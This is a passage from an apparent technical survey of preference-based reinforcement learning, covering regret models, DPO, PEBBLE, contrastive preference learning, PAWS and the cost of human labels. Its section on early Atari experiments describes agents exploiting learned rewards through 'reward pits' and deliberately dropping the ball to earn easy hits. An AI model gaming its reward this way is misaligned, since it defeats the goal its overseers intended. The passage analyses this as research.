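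They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy. The difference $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, called the optimal advantage, is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Regret adds up the shortfalls:

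$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The probability that a person prefers the first clip is the logistic function of the second clip's regret minus the first's. If the environment is deterministic, a clip's regret equals the value of its starting state minus the sum of the reward collected and the value of its final state.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of $-1$ for every step and starts five steps from its goal. In the first clip, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away, so the regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. In the second, it takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away, so the regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. Both clips have a partial return of $-2$, so a model based on partial return predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, whereas a model based on regret predicts that they will prefer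 the first clip 98% of the time.

Under the regret model, the answers also depend on any constant added to the reward at every step. In the docking example, adding 2 changes which actions are best, so it changes the regrets and the predicted answers. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited answers covering every possible pair of clips, a reward fitted with the regret model has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The proof relies on the fact that a clip has zero regret only if every action in it is a best action, so the highest-ranked clips show which actions are best in every state.

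To see how people choose between clips, researchers recruited subjects through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Ordinary roads cost 1 per step and brick roads 2, with small bonuses for coins and small penalties for roadblocks. The subjects learned these amounts as sums of money, practised driving and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 subjects.

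On answers not used to fit them, the partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The models assigned the subjects' actual answers a typical probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model describes the choices better, but much of what people chose remains unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that had moved the van into a better position.

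The difference also affected the policies. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial return model did, and with 180 or more, both always did. The team had collected part of the data specifically to improve the partial return model's results, and without that part, the model did worse than driving at random.

This was a small game without chance, played by people who knew the rules and the prices. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which seems less plausible for the movements of the joints in a backflip. Where chance matters, it also assumes that they judge the decision and ignore luck, so that buying a winning lottery ticket still counts as a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface. Christiano's contractors were told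 to judge only what they saw in the clip, which should have pushed them towards partial return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence raters deliberately so that they choose as the algorithm assumes. It considers partial return, regret and a third model, based on how much a clip changes the expected return.

Partial return remains attractive because it is simpler than regret, which depends on the best policy for the learned reward. That policy changes whenever the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a fixed set of policies and a reward linear in known features. Contrastive preference learning avoids the problem by learning a policy directly.

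### When the learned reward is really an advantage

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that fitting partial returns to their answers has worked so well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The partial-return and regret models both predict the answers from a sum over time steps, and the fitting procedure finds the function whose sum best predicts them. If the answers reflect regret, this function is the optimal advantage $A^*$, and the agent then trains on it as though it were a reward.

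Using the optimal advantage $A^*$ as the reward does no harm if the fit is perfect. Optimal actions earn zero and all others earn less, so an agent collects the most reward by always acting optimally, and the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. $A^*$ is the true reward after potential shaping with $\Phi=V^*$. Using it can also speed up learning, because the penalty for a mistake arrives immediately. In 100 grid worlds, agents learned faster from an advantage fitted to 100,000 simulated answers than from the true reward.

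A fit to real data contains errors, and the constant is again undetermined. Suppose the best actions come out at +0.1 instead of zero. A robot that can return to where it started then gains a little reward on every lap and, without discounting, should never finish. If every possible loop loses reward, the robot will finish even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, comparing training on the learned advantage with taking the action that has the highest advantage in each state. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total reward for the loop with the most reward correctly predicted which approach did better.

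Clips that continue past the end of an episode moved the values closer to zero but did not remove the bias. The researchers warn against concluding that partial return is therefore safe. They generated all the answers in these tests from the regret model, so the tests assume that people judge by regret. The evidence for that assumption comes mainly from the delivery game.

### Rewards that depend on what came before

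All these models add up rewards that depend only on the current observation and action, which does not suit every task. A robot landing on its foot should get much more reward if it has just turned over in the air than if it has only hopped, but the two landings may look identical. Christiano's Atari model received the last four frames, which is enough to detect motion but little more.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) introduced a reward model that can take earlier events into account and give some moments more weight than others. The score of a clip becomes

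$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to time $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. Both come from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A fall can then dominate the score even if the rest of the clip looks fine. With real human answers, the model solved a range of control tasks on which earlier approaches failed. The policy may need a memory as well, since an agent that sees only the present can't tell which landing will earn the reward.

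Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, note that such models still need many answers and remain sensitive to mistakes in them. They are more concerned that the models assume all answers come from one kind of person. If 60% of users prefer a fast walk and 40% a slow one, the Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of about 0.4, the same as it would for a single user who slightly prefers speed. A policy that maximises this reward walks fast for everyone, including the 40% who prefer a slow walk.

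Training a separate model for every user would take more answers than most people will give, so Kim and colleagues sort users into a small number of groups. Their program calculates how well each group's reward model fits a user's answers and assigns the user to the group whose model fits best. It then refits the models and repeats the process. Each user also has a small influence on the other groups' models, which keeps the model for a small group from overfitting. In simulated walking tasks with few answers, some of them wrong, this method served users better than a single policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user.

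Some methods ask users to rate single clips as good or bad instead of comparing two. The model uses a clip's average reward to predict the probability that a user rates it good. Adding a constant to every reward changes these predictions, so the ratings can determine the constant. But the zero point then depends on how strict the users are, so it may not match the point at which a robot should stop working.

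### What people rewarded in the early experiments

In the Atari and robot experiments, raters' preferences departed from the official score. Telling raters to prefer an upright robot helped the four-legged ant more than the hand-written bonus for staying upright that was already in the benchmark's reward. In Enduro, raters gave credit for closing in on another car. Under the partial return model, two clips without any overtaking should be nearly tied, whereas the regret model predicts that people will prefer the clip in which the car gains ground.

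The same habit caused trouble in other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, credit for exploring in a particular direction produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck. The raters also punished deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. The Breakout raters may have been following instructions, since Christiano's guide for that game listed hitting the ball first, and Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed their contractors similarly. Of the games Ibarz and colleagues tested, human answers worked better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider.

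Potential shaping suggests why credit for progress helps in some games and hurts in others. Under potential shaping without discounting, an agent that returns to its starting point gains nothing overall, because going back loses exactly the reward that going forward earned. A reward pit is a loop that yields a net gain. For example, the agent earns credit for heading towards a door, loses little or nothing when it drifts back, and can then repeat the loop. Dropping the ball for an easy hit works the same way. A rater who sees less than two seconds at a time can easily miss the loop, since each clip looks like progress. In Enduro, the guide told raters both to reward passing cars and to punish being passed, which may have removed any net gain from falling back and passing cars again.

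### Which of these problems arise with text

Reward models for text use the same formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it for a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The probability of the observed choice is the logistic function of $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$. The formula again depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the data cannot show whether all the responses to one prompt should score higher than all the responses to another. This is usually harmless, since the policy only has to choose among responses to the prompt it is given.

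Comparing a language model's responses avoids some of the difficulties of comparing clips. Both responses start from the same prompt, so raters don't have to judge between different starting situations, as they do when one clip shows a robot on its back and the other shows it in mid-stride. The reward model reads the whole prompt and response, so its score can depend on anything earlier in the text. Each response receives a single score whatever its length, so the policy can't collect a constant reward per step by making the response longer.

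Raters still disagree, and Liu and colleagues list this among the main statistical problems of the field. In conversations with several turns, it is also unclear how a choice relates to its later consequences. Knox and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that developers have usually trained chat assistants to maximise the score of the next response alone, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. They find no justification for this if the score is a reward, since whether a reply is good can depend on where it leads. The comparisons cannot be used to find a better value of $\gamma$ either, because each response counts as a single step.

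The practice makes more sense if the raters judged by regret. The score is then an advantage, which already includes the later effects of a response, so picking the highest-scoring response is right at every turn. The code would be the same either way. This only works if raters think about where a conversation is heading when they choose between two replies.

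## Training the policy on what was learned

Once there is a reward model, training the policy is mostly ordinary reinforcement learning, and Christiano and colleagues note that any suitable algorithm can do it. But the reward is *non-stationary*, meaning it changes during training. Suppose the backflipping robot finds that leaning far back earns it 0.8 per step. A person then rejects several clips in which it leans back and falls over, and after the reward model is next refit, the same movement earns 0.1. The policy has learned a habit that now earns little reward, and any record of its old reward is misleading.

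### Fresh experience or relabelled experience

*On-policy* algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done. Christiano and colleagues used two of them, A2C (advantage actor-critic) for Atari and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) for the robots. Both let the policy act, make the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and then discard the data, including any outdated rewards. The team kept the usual settings, except that they adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably. TRPO normally relies on limiting how far the policy can move in one update to keep it trying different actions, but that may not be enough if the reward changes after the policy has settled into one behaviour.

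Throwing data away means that the robot has to practise for much longer. *Off-policy* algorithms store every step in a *replay buffer* and train on it many times. One of them, soft actor-critic (SAC), learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. It repeatedly draws stored steps from the buffer and moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards

$$r_t + \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})$$

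where $\bar V$ is the current estimate of how valuable the next state is. The reward $r_t$ comes from the buffer. If some of the stored rewards come from an early reward model and others from a later one, $Q$ learns a mixture that matches neither.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved this by recalculating the stored rewards. The buffer contains the observations and actions, so the newest reward model can score them all again without any further human answers. The full procedure is:

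1. The robot explores for 10,000 steps without any feedback. Its only reward is for novelty, $\log\lVert s_t - s_t^{k}\rVert$, where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the buffer. SAC trains the policy on this reward.
2. The program selects a batch of clip pairs and asks for comparisons. It favours pairs for which the predicted probability is closest to one half.
3. The reward model, an ensemble of three networks, trains on all the answers so far.
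4. The program replaces every reward in the buffer with the new model's prediction, including the rewards for novelty.
5. The robot goes on practising, and SAC trains on random samples from the buffer. After a fixed number of rounds the procedure returns to step 2.

In the 2017 experiments, the robot flailed at first, so its early clips looked alike and were hard to judge. The first step addresses this by having the robot explore, after which it moves in more varied and coherent ways and the first comparisons are more informative. The exploration data can also be relabelled and used to train the robot on the actual task. Lee and colleagues keep the policy from this phase but start with a new $Q$, because the old one estimated future novelty.

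PEBBLE tested its two additions, relabelling and an exploration phase, on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk from 1,400 answers given by a synthetic oracle. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and exploration made learning faster and raised final performance. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. An on-policy version of the 2017 method received at least as many answers as PEBBLE but did worse than the same on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE therefore also needs fewer human labels. The exploration phase improved the on-policy method on two of the three tasks, but that method could not reuse the exploration data to train its policy.

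### Starting from a pretrained policy

Language models start from a very different place. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, began with a version of GPT-2 that could already write fluent text. They wanted to change what it wrote without ruining that ability, so they kept the trained policy $\pi$ close to the original model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The training objective was

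$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $y$ is a piece of behaviour, such as a whole answer to a prompt. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical and grows as $\pi$ produces more behaviour that is unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

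Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, as an entropy bonus does, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In some of their tasks it also defined part of the goal, because people judged only whether a passage was cheerful or descriptive, and the penalty had to keep the passage coherent and on topic.

Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes drifted very different distances from the reference, so for some experiments the team set a target distance and had the program adjust $\beta$ by up to 2% per update.

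Here too, the reward could change during training. In some runs the team kept collecting new comparisons and refitted the reward model 19 times. On one summarisation task, 71% of the time people preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a fixed reward model, but on the simpler style tasks refitting made no difference. A policy that stays near its reference keeps producing text like that in the original comparisons, which may be why a fixed reward model was sometimes good enough.

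### What the penalty does to probabilities

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the solution as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence.

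Suppose the reference policy produces a certain behaviour with probability 0.001, and its reward is 5 higher than that of everything else. With $\beta=1$, its weight is multiplied by $e^5\approx148$, so its new probability is

$$\frac{0.001\times148}{0.001\times148+0.999}\approx0.13$$

With $\beta=0.5$ the factor is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ and the probability rises to 96%. The table shows how much depends on the starting point.

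| Reference probability | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would prefer this behaviour to any of the others 99.3% of the time. The policy still shows it only 13% of the time at $\beta=1$, because the reference policy rarely did. The table also gives only the ideal result of training. A reinforcement learning algorithm must produce the behaviour by chance before it can reinforce it, which takes about a million tries in the second row.

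Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whatever has the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. It would be a serious problem for a writing program, which would produce the same text every time, but it matters less for a robot learning to do a backflip, because the robot can acceptably repeat its best one.

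The formula does not require text. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) illustrates it with points in a plane. The reference distribution consists of several clusters, and the reward is how far to the right a point lies. A strong penalty shifts the points slightly and preserves the clusters. As the penalty shrinks, the points move further to the right and the clusters disappear. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of states. In an environment with chance events, however, a policy may be unable to match this ideal distribution, because it can make a good action more likely but can't change the odds of a lucky outcome once the action has been taken.

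The method needs a good generative model of behaviour. The program must be able to sample behaviour from the reference policy and calculate its probability. Useful behaviour must also be reasonably likely from the start. An untrained robot meets the first requirement but not the second. If its chance of doing a backflip is one in a billion, multiplying that chance by 22,000 raises it to only about one in 45,000, and the penalty otherwise preserves the robot's flailing. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations is a better reference, and pretrained robot models can now provide one for physical machines.

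When there are finitely many actions, the entropy bonus in SAC is equivalent, apart from a constant, to a penalty on the distance from a reference policy that chooses every action with equal probability. The bonus in effect keeps an agent trained from scratch close to random behaviour, which is a reasonable default when no better reference policy exists.

Penalizing departures from a reference policy can hinder learning even when the reference is good. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty by how certain the pretrained model was at each point, so departures are penalized less where that model was unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems, but it doesn't help when the pretrained model is confidently wrong.

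### An answer as a single action

The solution also works in reverse. Given a policy and its reference, we can calculate the reward for which that policy would be optimal:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt. In the example with $\beta=1$, the good behaviour went from a probability of 0.001 to 0.129, and the logarithm of that ratio is 4.86. The rest fell from 0.999 to 0.871, which gives −0.14. The difference is 5, the original gap in reward.

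Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this to train a policy without a separate reward model. They put the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. This is fortunate, because calculating $Z(x)$ would mean adding up all possible answers. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

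$$-\log\,\text{logistic}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it adjusts the policy more strongly when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. With it, direct preference optimisation (DPO) did at least as well as reinforcement learning on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. The KL penalty remains because the loss compares the policy with the reference policy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also points out. But a fixed set of answers now gives a fixed training target, which removes the problem of a changing reward.

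DPO treats the whole answer as one action, although the model writes it word by word. This is reasonable because each new word is added to the text and nothing else happens before the person judges the finished answer. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Researchers call a problem with one action and one reward per situation a *contextual bandit*.

In a robot's clip, by contrast, the robot may slip or a ball may bounce unexpectedly between two actions. Two clips also usually start from different states, so the terms for the starting states don't cancel.

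### Removing the reward model from control tasks

One way to handle sequences is to keep the $Q$-function and drop the reward model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, observe that, for a fixed policy, each determines the other. The reward is the part of $Q$ that the expected value of the next state doesn't explain:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

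They substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula and train $Q$ directly on the comparisons, while an off-policy algorithm keeps improving the policy. Adding a constant to every reward raises $Q$, and comparisons can't determine that constant, so $Q$ could grow indefinitely. A penalty on large implied rewards prevents this.

On benchmarks with human answers, the method performed about as well as more complex transformer-based methods, with fewer parameters and less variation between runs. It reduces to DPO when there is only one action. The implied reward still changes whenever $Q$ or the policy does, so the method only partly avoids the problem of a changing reward.

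Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the $Q$-function as well. They assume that people judge clips by regret, so that the answers reveal the optimal advantage $A^*$, not the reward. If the agent also receives an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$, the advantage has a simple relation to the best policy:

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

The advantage of each action in a clip can therefore be replaced by the logarithm of its probability under the policy. For a preferred clip $\sigma^+$ and a rejected clip $\sigma^-$, the loss is

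$$-\log\,\text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right)$$

For example, a policy might give the actions in one two-step clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in another 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.2 and 0.1, so with $\alpha=\gamma=1$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is $0.2/(0.2+0.1)$, or 67%. If the person prefers the first clip, training raises the probabilities of its actions and lowers those of the actions in the second.

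The two clips can start in any state, because an advantage already accounts for the value of the current state. The advantages also cannot all shift by a constant, since the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to one. With unlimited answers that follow the regret model, the method provably finds the best policy. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, and some of them favour actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the sum for the rejected clip by a factor below one. Raising the probabilities of the actions in both clips by the same amount then lowers the loss, which keeps the policy close to the actions in the clips.

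They tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as pressing a button and opening a drawer. The clips came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program judged which clip in each pair was better. The main alternative learned a reward and then used reinforcement learning on the stored data. Contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks when the policy received the robot's state and there was one comparison for every two clips. With images instead, the two methods did about equally well when there were few comparisons per clip. With many, contrastive preference learning did better on four tasks and tied on a fifth. It trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, while the alternative took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million.

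The program's answers followed the regret model, which the method also assumes. Results with human answers were less consistent. The method scored 109 on one set of hopper data, where two competitors scored 89 and 87, but 48 on one set of walker data, where they scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the regret model was a poor fit for the walker answers, because they came from one person following rules planned in advance. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 human answers, so the researchers also had to train a model of the person's choices between whole clips and use it to generate many more comparisons.

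### Copying the better clips

A 2026 method keeps a learned score but changes how the policy uses it. A model trained on comparisons learns to predict totals for whole clips, yet most algorithms then ask it about single steps, where many different scores would fit the same answers. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid such questions. They fit an advantage model $A$ to the comparisons and use it only to score whole clips. The policy then imitates every action in the dataset, with a weight that depends on its clip:

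$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\tau}\ e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}\sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in\tau}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This is the KL solution again, with the recorded clips $\tau$ in place of a reference policy and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is too large, the policy copies good and bad clips alike, and if it is too small, a few clips dominate. Taranovic and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by fixing the effective number of clips, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four clips with equal weights count as four, but weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 count as only 1.6. On the robot-arm tasks, they set this number to 10% of the dataset.

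The recorded clips came from four policies ranging from poor to good, and an expert policy supplied the comparisons. The table gives average success rates on ten Meta-World tasks.

| Method | 50 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all clips equally | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Learned advantage with offline reinforcement learning | 48.9% | 70.7% |
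| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |

PAWS has a clear lead with 500 answers but is barely ahead of Preference Transformer with 50. With 50 answers, the two methods without a separate reward or advantage model do worse than plain imitation. Contrastive preference learning used 10,000 comparisons even in the sparser of its original tests, so skipping the reward model may save computation but require more answers. On four locomotion tasks, the better version of PAWS had the highest average return with both 50 and 500 answers.

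Much of the gain comes from scoring whole clips. When Taranovic and colleagues used the same kind of advantage model to weight single steps, the success rate with 500 answers fell from 78% to 67% for the simple network and 63% for the transformer. They also asked ten people to make 50 comparisons each on two tasks. When opening a door, the simple-network version succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for imitation. When pressing a button, it led Preference Transformer by one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

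PAWS gives every action in a clip the same weight, so the policy also copies the mistakes in a good clip. The test data suited this method because each clip came from a single policy and was therefore fairly consistent in quality. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to work better when good and bad actions are mixed at random. The policy also learns only from recorded actions, so it is unlikely to learn a backflip from clips that contain nothing like one. Taranovic and colleagues plan to let the policy collect new clips and answers as it improves, which would again mean training on a changing score.

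## What human feedback costs and how the cost is cut

PAWS needed 500 answers to pull clearly ahead of its competitors. Whether that is a lot depends on what an answer costs. If people give $N$ answers, take $t$ hours over each and earn $w$ an hour, training an agent costs

$$N\,t\,w + E$$

where $E$ pays for the agent's practice, in computer time or in wear on a robot. $N$ falls if each answer carries more information, and $t$ rises with the length of the clips. The wage $w$ depends on how much expertise a judgement takes. $E$ matters because an agent usually has to practise for a long time before it produces anything worth comparing.

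### The bill in 2017 and 2018

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, who took three to five seconds to answer the average query. At that rate, 5,000 answers take about five hours, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Training the agent took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics card and cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of answers was already bringing diminishing returns. Halving it would have cut the total cost from $61 to $43, and halving it again would have saved only another $9.

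With a reward model, people have to judge less than 1% of what the agent does, which keeps the cost low. In the 2018 Atari experiments, the agent played 50 million steps, or about 926 hours at 15 steps a second. Paying someone the minimum wage to watch all of it would have cost about $6,700.

The $36 does not cover the time people spend waiting between labelling sessions. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people give 750 answers an hour, so the full schedule of 6,800 takes about nine hours of work. But their contractors labelled new clips only about every six hours, over a run of about ten days. Each session averaged roughly twelve minutes of work, yet somebody had to be available day and night. The contractors in the 2017 study worked at uneven rates, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this produced too many answers about a narrow range of situations. One contractor strayed from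 the usual labelling schedule, and the hopper's progress became irregular.

An hour of comparing clips also provides little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate a few hundred bits, and a short calculation supports this. Each choice carries at most one bit, so 750 choices an hour carry at most 750 bits. If the annotator picks the wrong clip 5% of the time, the maximum falls to 0.71 bits per choice, and at 10% it falls to 0.53. The error rates in these experiments were roughly 5% to 10%, which lowers the maximum to between 400 and 540 bits an hour. Answers that the reward model could already have predicted add even less.

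A demonstration conveys more per minute than comparisons do. The game tester's recordings lasted between 12 and 84 minutes per game, and Ibarz and colleagues found that adding them typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The saving was larger in Qbert, where about three hours of human time with demonstrations produced better play than nine hours without them. However, these figures count an hour of the tester's time as equal to an hour of a contractor's, and contractors would normally be cheaper because they needed hardly any training.

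### Choosing which clips to show

Because each answer carries so little information, Christiano and colleagues tried to choose useful pairs of clips instead of picking them at random. They trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers. Their program then drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. The researchers called this a crude approximation to asking the most valuable question, and in some tasks it made the agent perform worse.

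Later evidence is mixed. Ibarz and colleagues found that this kind of selection did no better than random choice and slowed reward model training, so they chose clips at random. In PEBBLE, two ways of favouring uncertain pairs beat random choice when a four-legged robot learned to walk, but neither helped on two easier tasks.

One reason may be that a reward model's predictions can be uncertain for behaviour the agent no longer produces. Suppose the three models' predictions differ on clips of the backflipping robot flailing on the floor, as it did early in training. A person's answer about those clips would improve the reward model but would not improve the policy, because the robot no longer flails. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this problem and suggests choosing clips from the agent's recent behaviour.

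Another reason lies in the measure of uncertainty. A good question is one whose answer the program cannot predict, but which a person with settled preferences could answer easily. Let $P$ be the probability that one plausible reward model gives to the person choosing the first clip, and let

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

be the uncertainty of such a choice in bits. The expected information gain is then

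$$H(\text{average of } P) - \text{average of } H(P)$$

with both averages taken over the plausible models. The first term is how uncertain the program is about the answer. The second is how uncertain it would remain if it knew which model was right. The table compares four questions, using two equally plausible models.

| Predictions of the two models | Uncertainty of the average prediction | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Information gain |
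|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 1.00 bit | 0.20 | 0.12 bits |
| 0.41 and 0.01 | 0.74 bits | 0.20 | 0.21 bits |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.00 bit | 0.40 | 0.53 bits |

Choosing questions by how uncertain the models' average prediction is would rank the first question as highly as the last, even though both models give even odds on the first and its answer can't show which model is right. Choosing by how much the models disagree avoids that mistake, but it ranks the middle two questions equally when one is nearly twice as useful.

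Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues studied this choice for driving preferences. Their 2017 method, volume removal, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as keeping to the lane and staying clear of other cars. Each answer makes some sets of weights less plausible. The program asks the question that guarantees the largest total reduction in plausibility, whichever answer the person gives. This rule has a flaw if people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. When a clip is compared with itself, either answer halves the plausibility of every set of weights (first row of the table). No question can guarantee a larger reduction, yet the answer reveals nothing about the person's preferences.

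Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reports that choosing queries for the highest information gain was ten times as data-efficient as baselines such as volume removal, though this does not show a tenfold gain over random queries. Sadigh herself took a less hopeful view a few years later, writing with Hejna in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) that active methods with simple reward models were in practice not significantly more data-efficient than random sampling. Even so, they used disagreement to choose queries in their own experiments.

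Information gain is also hard to compute for a neural network, because the program needs many plausible networks to average over, and training each one separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, get around this in three steps:

1. They train one network briefly on a small set of answers and record how its weights change.
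2. From this record they extract 200 directions in which to vary the network, which replace its several thousand separate weights.
3. They keep a probability distribution over positions along these directions and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements.

The program can then draw any number of plausible networks. Training was about five times as fast as with an ensemble, largely because the filter updates on each new answer without reprocessing the old ones.

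Zhou and Biyik compared this method with four others on 12 simulated tasks, with a limit of 60 synthetic answers each. Information gain was the only rule for choosing questions that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. Biyik helped to develop the rule, so an independent comparison would be welcome, but the result fits the earlier disappointing results from choosing questions by disagreement. It is less clear that better questions lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods produced similar policies, which did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward or slightly worse. Their method was mainly better at predicting the oracle's answers, and faster.

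Choosing questions well takes computing time, and the person may have to wait while it happens. Bıyık therefore developed ways to select a whole batch of questions at once. The questions must be varied as well as informative, since otherwise a batch might contain ten nearly identical questions.

The alternative is to get more information from each response. Bıyık's group has built interfaces that let people say how much better one clip is than another, or whether they want more or less of some attribute, such as speed. In another system, people comment on a single clip in ordinary language. This was almost twice as fast as comparing pairs, partly because people had only one clip to watch.

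### Getting more from the same answers

Reducing the number of labels became more important when researchers moved on to harder tasks. According to Hejna and Sadigh, PEBBLE needed 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer with a simulated robot arm. At four seconds per label, a person would spend about 28 hours comparing clips for this one task.

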